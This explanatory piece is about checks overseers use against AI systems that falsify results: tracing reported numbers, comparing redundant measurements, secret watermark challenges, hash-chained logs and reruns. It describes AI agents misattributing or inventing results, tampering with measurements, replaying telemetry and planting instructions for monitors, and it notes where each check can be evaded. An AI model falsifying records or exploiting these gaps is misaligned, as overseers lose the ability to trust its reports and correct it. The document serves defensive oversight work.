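If a falsifier can match the statistics of honest data, an overseer needs other methods. The overseer can trace a number to the run that produced it, compare several records of the same event, send a signal that only a live sensor would record, protect the log against later changes, or rerun the work.

### Tracing a number to its source

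Tracing is the main defence against misattribution, the commonest problem that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found with unsupported numbers in papers by AI research agents. Their labelled sample contained 211 numbers that reported a result, and human annotators traced 158 of them to the right source. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed and six had no supporting entry at all. (Weighting for how the researchers chose the sample lowers the misattributed share to about four in five.)

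In one paper, an agent reported that a method multiplied the computation required by 1.57, but the only matching figure in the files was the time one step had taken, 1.57 seconds. Other agents reported a standard deviation as an average error, or a single run's result as the average of three runs.

Searching an agent's files for each reported number misses most of these mistakes, because the files contain so many values that nearly any short number will match one. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the wrong values still appeared somewhere in the files.

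Their program, the claim-to-evidence checker, also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label the matching value in the files. It searches only result files, ignoring the agent's code, notes and drafts. If C is the set of words around the reported number and E is the set of words in the label and file name, the score is

|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where C ∩ E contains the words they share and C ∪ E contains all the words in either. Suppose a sentence has eight relevant words and a label has four. If they share three, there are nine different words in total and the score is 3 / (√9 × √8) = 0.35. If they share only one, the score is 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12.

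A wrong number could still match a value with a similar label by chance, so the checker repeats the search with up to ten decoys. The decoys are the reported number plus or minus 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the reported number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker matched this to 0.87487 in a results file, under a label that also described an entropy in bits, and no decoy scored as high. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring match was a configuration setting, at 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

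Of the 85 numbers the checker certified in the labelled sample, annotators judged 78 traceable (92%). With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 84% to 97%. The 92% may also be slightly too high, because when the main annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source".

Comparing words excluded the most misattributed numbers. The decoys did not improve accuracy on the labelled sample, but with them the checker certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong values, compared with 18.9% without them. The decoys would matter more if an agent had invented its results.

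The checker certifies only about 23% of reported numbers. Most of the others were traceable, but the checker could not certify them, often because a sentence contained several results or a log had vague labels. An overseer who treated every uncertified number as false would usually be wrong.

A language model can review some of the remainder. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted nearly all the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The checker accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers. On claims the researchers had not used to tune any method, Claude and the checker agreed in accepting 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable.

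Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 papers from the benchmark. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had 14% of its numbers certified, although the benchmark's AI judge had rated its integrity highly. Only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper covered tracing numbers, so it may have checked the main results and missed problems elsewhere.

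The checker also assumes that the result files contain real results. If an agent invented a value, saved it in a results file under the right label and then reported it, the checker would probably certify it.

In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose recording the links between claims and results while the agent works instead of reconstructing them later. Each claim in a draft would have its own entry, linked to the results file that supports it and to the exact value used. If a paper claimed a gain of 4.2 percentage points and the linked file showed a smaller gain, a verification program would mark the claim as unsupported. Corrections would add new entries without erasing the old ones. This would make claims easier to trace, but an agent that writes its own links could still point to a false file.

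An overseer can also have other AI systems read the whole transcript. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) used one model to propose violations of research integrity and a model from a different company to verify them. On 60 transcripts that experts had labelled, the system found 83% of the violations the experts had identified, and 87% of the violations it reported matched one of these. It reported at least one violation in 299 of 300 other transcripts, most often misreported results or inflated contributions. That rate may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left test answers within reach and did not enforce the time limits. Like the checker, this method depends on a genuine record.

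### Comparing measurements that should agree

In Zhao's example of the emailed document, an agent that falsified its own log would also have to falsify the authorization server's and the mail gateway's logs to keep all three consistent. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied what an overseer can do when the falsifier succeeds and all the measurements are consistent. They define measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result.

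One idea is that failed tampering attempts can help reveal successful ones. Suppose two cameras watch a diamond in a vault. If an AI system steals the diamond but hacks only one camera, the two pictures will differ.

If a falsifier has a 90% chance of altering each of three independent records, all three will agree after one attempt about 73% of the time. Over 20 attempts, the chance that the records never disagree is about 0.2%. But adding more records will not help if a single password gives access to all of them.

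Roger and colleagues used disagreements like these to train a detector. They divided their data into a trusted set, with simple cases where people could rule out tampering, and an untrusted set, with some unlabelled tampering. They trained a language model to predict the measurements from a description of what had happened. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagreed, and used it on untrusted cases in which every measurement looked good. They hoped that a model good enough to predict the measurements would also represent whether someone had tampered with them.

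They tested this method and several others on four datasets. The table includes the AUROC for predicting individual measurements, which shows how well the model had learned the task before anyone used it to detect tampering.

| Dataset | What the overseer wants to know | Measurements | AUROC for predicting measurements | Detection of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a short program leave the diamond in place? | Shine, hardness and description of the vault's contents | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
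| Generated stories | Did a fictional AI really earn its target profit? | The bank's website, a call to the bank and its transactions | 0.92 | Three methods beat the baselines but remained far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a stated condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | 0.84 | The best method beat the baselines but remained far from its target |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of five to ten tests | 0.77 | No method did clearly better than the baselines |

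In one diamond case, the thief leaves a rock as hard as a diamond, and other code makes the vault report a diamond's shine and description, so all three measurements look normal. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close the best methods came to a detector trained on the correct answers.

In the program dataset, an honest but faulty program often passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement is not always evidence of tampering. Before treating a disagreement as suspicious, an overseer has to know how often honest records disagree, for instance because two clocks are a few seconds apart.

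These experiments are also a poor guide to how the methods would perform against a capable falsifier. The researchers constructed the cases, and no AI system was trying to evade the detector. GPT-4 wrote the stories and decided both what the auditor would find and whether the profit was real, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. The overseer also needs access to the internal activity of a suitable model, which an outside evaluator may not have.

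A more basic objection, raised by a commenter on the post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, is that robust, redundant measurements are impossible for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI systems to do. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that some things may be hard or expensive to measure in several ways, but they are more optimistic about tasks with concrete results that appear quickly. If an AI system ran a power plant, for example, overseers could check whether it was generating electricity or just buying it elsewhere and reselling it. Research on AI safety would be much harder to check if people could recognise a good solution only once it was complete.

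The disagreement is therefore largely about which tasks matter most. Overseers can often get redundant records of a chip's power use or an agent's emails, but it is harder to find three independent measures of whether an agent's long report is sound.

A later post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, compares measurement tampering with the broader problem of training an AI system to give correct answers when its supervisors can't reliably judge them. It argues that looking for confident and consistent answers is not enough, because a model could just as consistently report what people believe rather than what is true. Measurement tampering has a more specific structure that a detector might exploit, which is a reason to keep looking for better detectors, though it doesn't show that any existing one works.

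### Sending a secret challenge

Sensors may agree because someone is replaying old readings from all of them. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, hid its sabotage of Iranian uranium centrifuges this way, by showing operators readings recorded during normal operation.

In 2009, the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence that became known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret, random signal to the commands it sends to a machine, for example by slightly varying a motor's speed. Live sensors should reflect these changes after the usual delay. A recording of earlier sensor data reflects the random signal in use when it was made, which is unrelated to the current one.

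An overseer could test a chip's telemetry in much the same way, by making it do short bursts of extra work at random times and calculating

response = average power during bursts − average power at other times

The response should be positive if the readings are live and close to zero if they are a replay. Suppose half of the readings fall within bursts and, apart from the effect of the bursts, the readings vary independently. If a burst raises power by one standard deviation, the overseer needs about 44 readings to keep the false-positive and miss rates at 5% each. If it raises power by only a fifth of a standard deviation, the overseer needs about 1,080. Both numbers would probably be higher in practice, because real power readings resemble the ones just before them. Larger bursts let the overseer detect a replay sooner but interfere more with the chip's normal work.

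A challenge would also expose telemetry that a program had fabricated without information about the bursts. But an operator who can see the bursts could add matching jumps to the recording. This is a serious problem for AI monitoring, because an operator who controls the chip's software will usually know what work the chip is doing. The overseer would be safer measuring the power with a separate probe that the operator can't read or alter.

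A correct response shows only that the readings are live. An operator who subtracted 50 watts from every genuine reading would still pass, because the difference between the two averages would stay the same. To catch this, the overseer would have to know how much power the chip should use.

An overseer could also put a new random number in each evaluation task and require the answer to depend on it. The developer could not then resubmit an old log, because it would not contain the right answer. However, the developer could still run the new task and falsify the result.

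### Keeping logs that reveal later changes

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, METR, October 2026) argues that overseers should treat the programs that record and display an AI system's actions as security-critical. It notes that systems in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their logs and written reasoning, which made their misbehaviour easier to notice. But logs are useful against a hostile system only if it can't tamper with them.

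Rein also recommends that programs treat transcripts as untrusted input, as if an attacker had written them. A transcript might contain instructions for an AI monitor to ignore the next action, and protecting the file from changes would not prevent that.

To prevent later tampering, an overseer can store logs in an append-only system, which accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones. An administrator with enough access may still be able to get around this. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short digital fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Each fingerprint in the chain depends on the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

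hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and someone changes entry 500. Every fingerprint from the 500th onward will change. An overseer who has kept the original final fingerprint can recalculate the chain and see that the new final fingerprint doesn't match.

The overseer has to keep that fingerprint somewhere the falsifier can't reach. Anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate the last 501 fingerprints almost instantly, and the altered chain will look consistent. If the overseer receives the latest fingerprint every minute, a falsifier has at most about a minute to change an entry unnoticed. The fingerprints also reveal almost nothing about long, unpredictable entries, so a developer could commit to a confidential log and disclose it only if there were an investigation.

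Digital signatures add evidence of who wrote an entry. The program that carries out an agent's commands can sign each entry with a secret key that the agent doesn't have. It can also replace the key after every entry and destroy the old one, so that an attacker who steals the current key could forge future entries but not earlier ones.

None of this guarantees that an entry is accurate. If a broken sensor reports 60 degrees when the chip is at 80, the chain will preserve the 60. It would also have preserved the false commands in OpenAI's transcripts if the agents had spoofed them before the recorder received them. A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Numbering the entries helps reveal deletions, but an agent that acts through a channel without a recorder leaves no gap in the numbers.

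Calculating fingerprints takes very little computation. Most of the effort goes into running a recorder that the AI system can't control, protecting its keys and sending every important action through it.

### Running the work again

Repeating an evaluation can catch a false score even when all the other records support it. Suppose the system from the earlier example, which really scores 70% but reports 80% with realistic variation between runs, is given 100 new tasks drawn at random from the same large pool. The overseer flags the report if the system passes 72 or fewer. This would flag a system that really scores 80% only about 3% of the time, and the 70% system about 70% of the time. With 400 tasks and a cut-off of 306, the overseer would catch the false report more than 99% of the time and wrongly flag about 5% of honest ones.

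The new score should rarely match the old one exactly, because many systems generate text partly at random and small differences in software or hardware can change an answer. The overseer has to allow for this normal variation, so an exaggeration of one or two points is hard to detect without a very large number of tasks.

If a developer reports many separate evaluations, the overseer can repeat a random sample of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reported evaluations are false. A sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one false evaluation. If only one evaluation is false, the chance is 6%. The overseer should choose the sample after receiving fingerprints of all 1,000 logs. Otherwise, the developer could report the chosen evaluations accurately and falsify the rest.

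Rescoring the original answers takes fewer resources than generating new ones. It catches scores that someone changed after the test, as well as a faulty or altered grading program. Atinafu and Cohen's reference program worked this way. But rescoring can't show whether someone wrote the answers after the test, so the overseer still needs to repeat some evaluations from the beginning.

A rerun requires the same version of the model, the same tools and similar tasks. If the overseer accesses the model through the developer's servers, the developer could substitute a stronger model. Reruns are also better at checking abilities than past behaviour. For example, whether a system deletes a customer's files in a rerun doesn't establish whether it deleted them in the original run.

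### Choosing a check

The costs below are relative, since they depend on how much equipment an overseer already has.

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing numbers | Honest, clearly labelled result files | Misattributed numbers and numbers with no source | Little computing, but people must review many uncertified numbers |
| Comparing measurements | Several records that a falsifier can't alter together | Changes or omissions that affect only some records | Extra sensors or separate logs |
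| Secret challenges | A signal the falsifier can't see and a sensor that responds to it | Replayed readings and readings invented without knowledge of the signal | Slight disruption to normal work |
| Hash-chained logs | A protected recorder and outside copies of the fingerprints | Later edits, deletions and reordering | Little computing, but secure equipment and key management |
| Reruns | The same model, tools and suitable tasks | Results that the system can't reproduce | Computing in proportion to the amount repeated |

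Tracing numbers and checking fingerprints require so little computing that an overseer could do both for every report. Reruns make more sense for a random sample and for results that affect an important decision, such as whether to release a model.

The right check also depends on when the falsification happened. If an agent changes a benchmark score from 70% to 80% in its report but not in the results file, tracing the number back to the file should reveal the difference. If the agent also edits the file after the overseer has received a fingerprint of it, the hash chain will expose the change. But if the agent writes 80% in the file from the start, both checks may pass. The overseer would then need a separate record of the agent's answers or a rerun of the benchmark.
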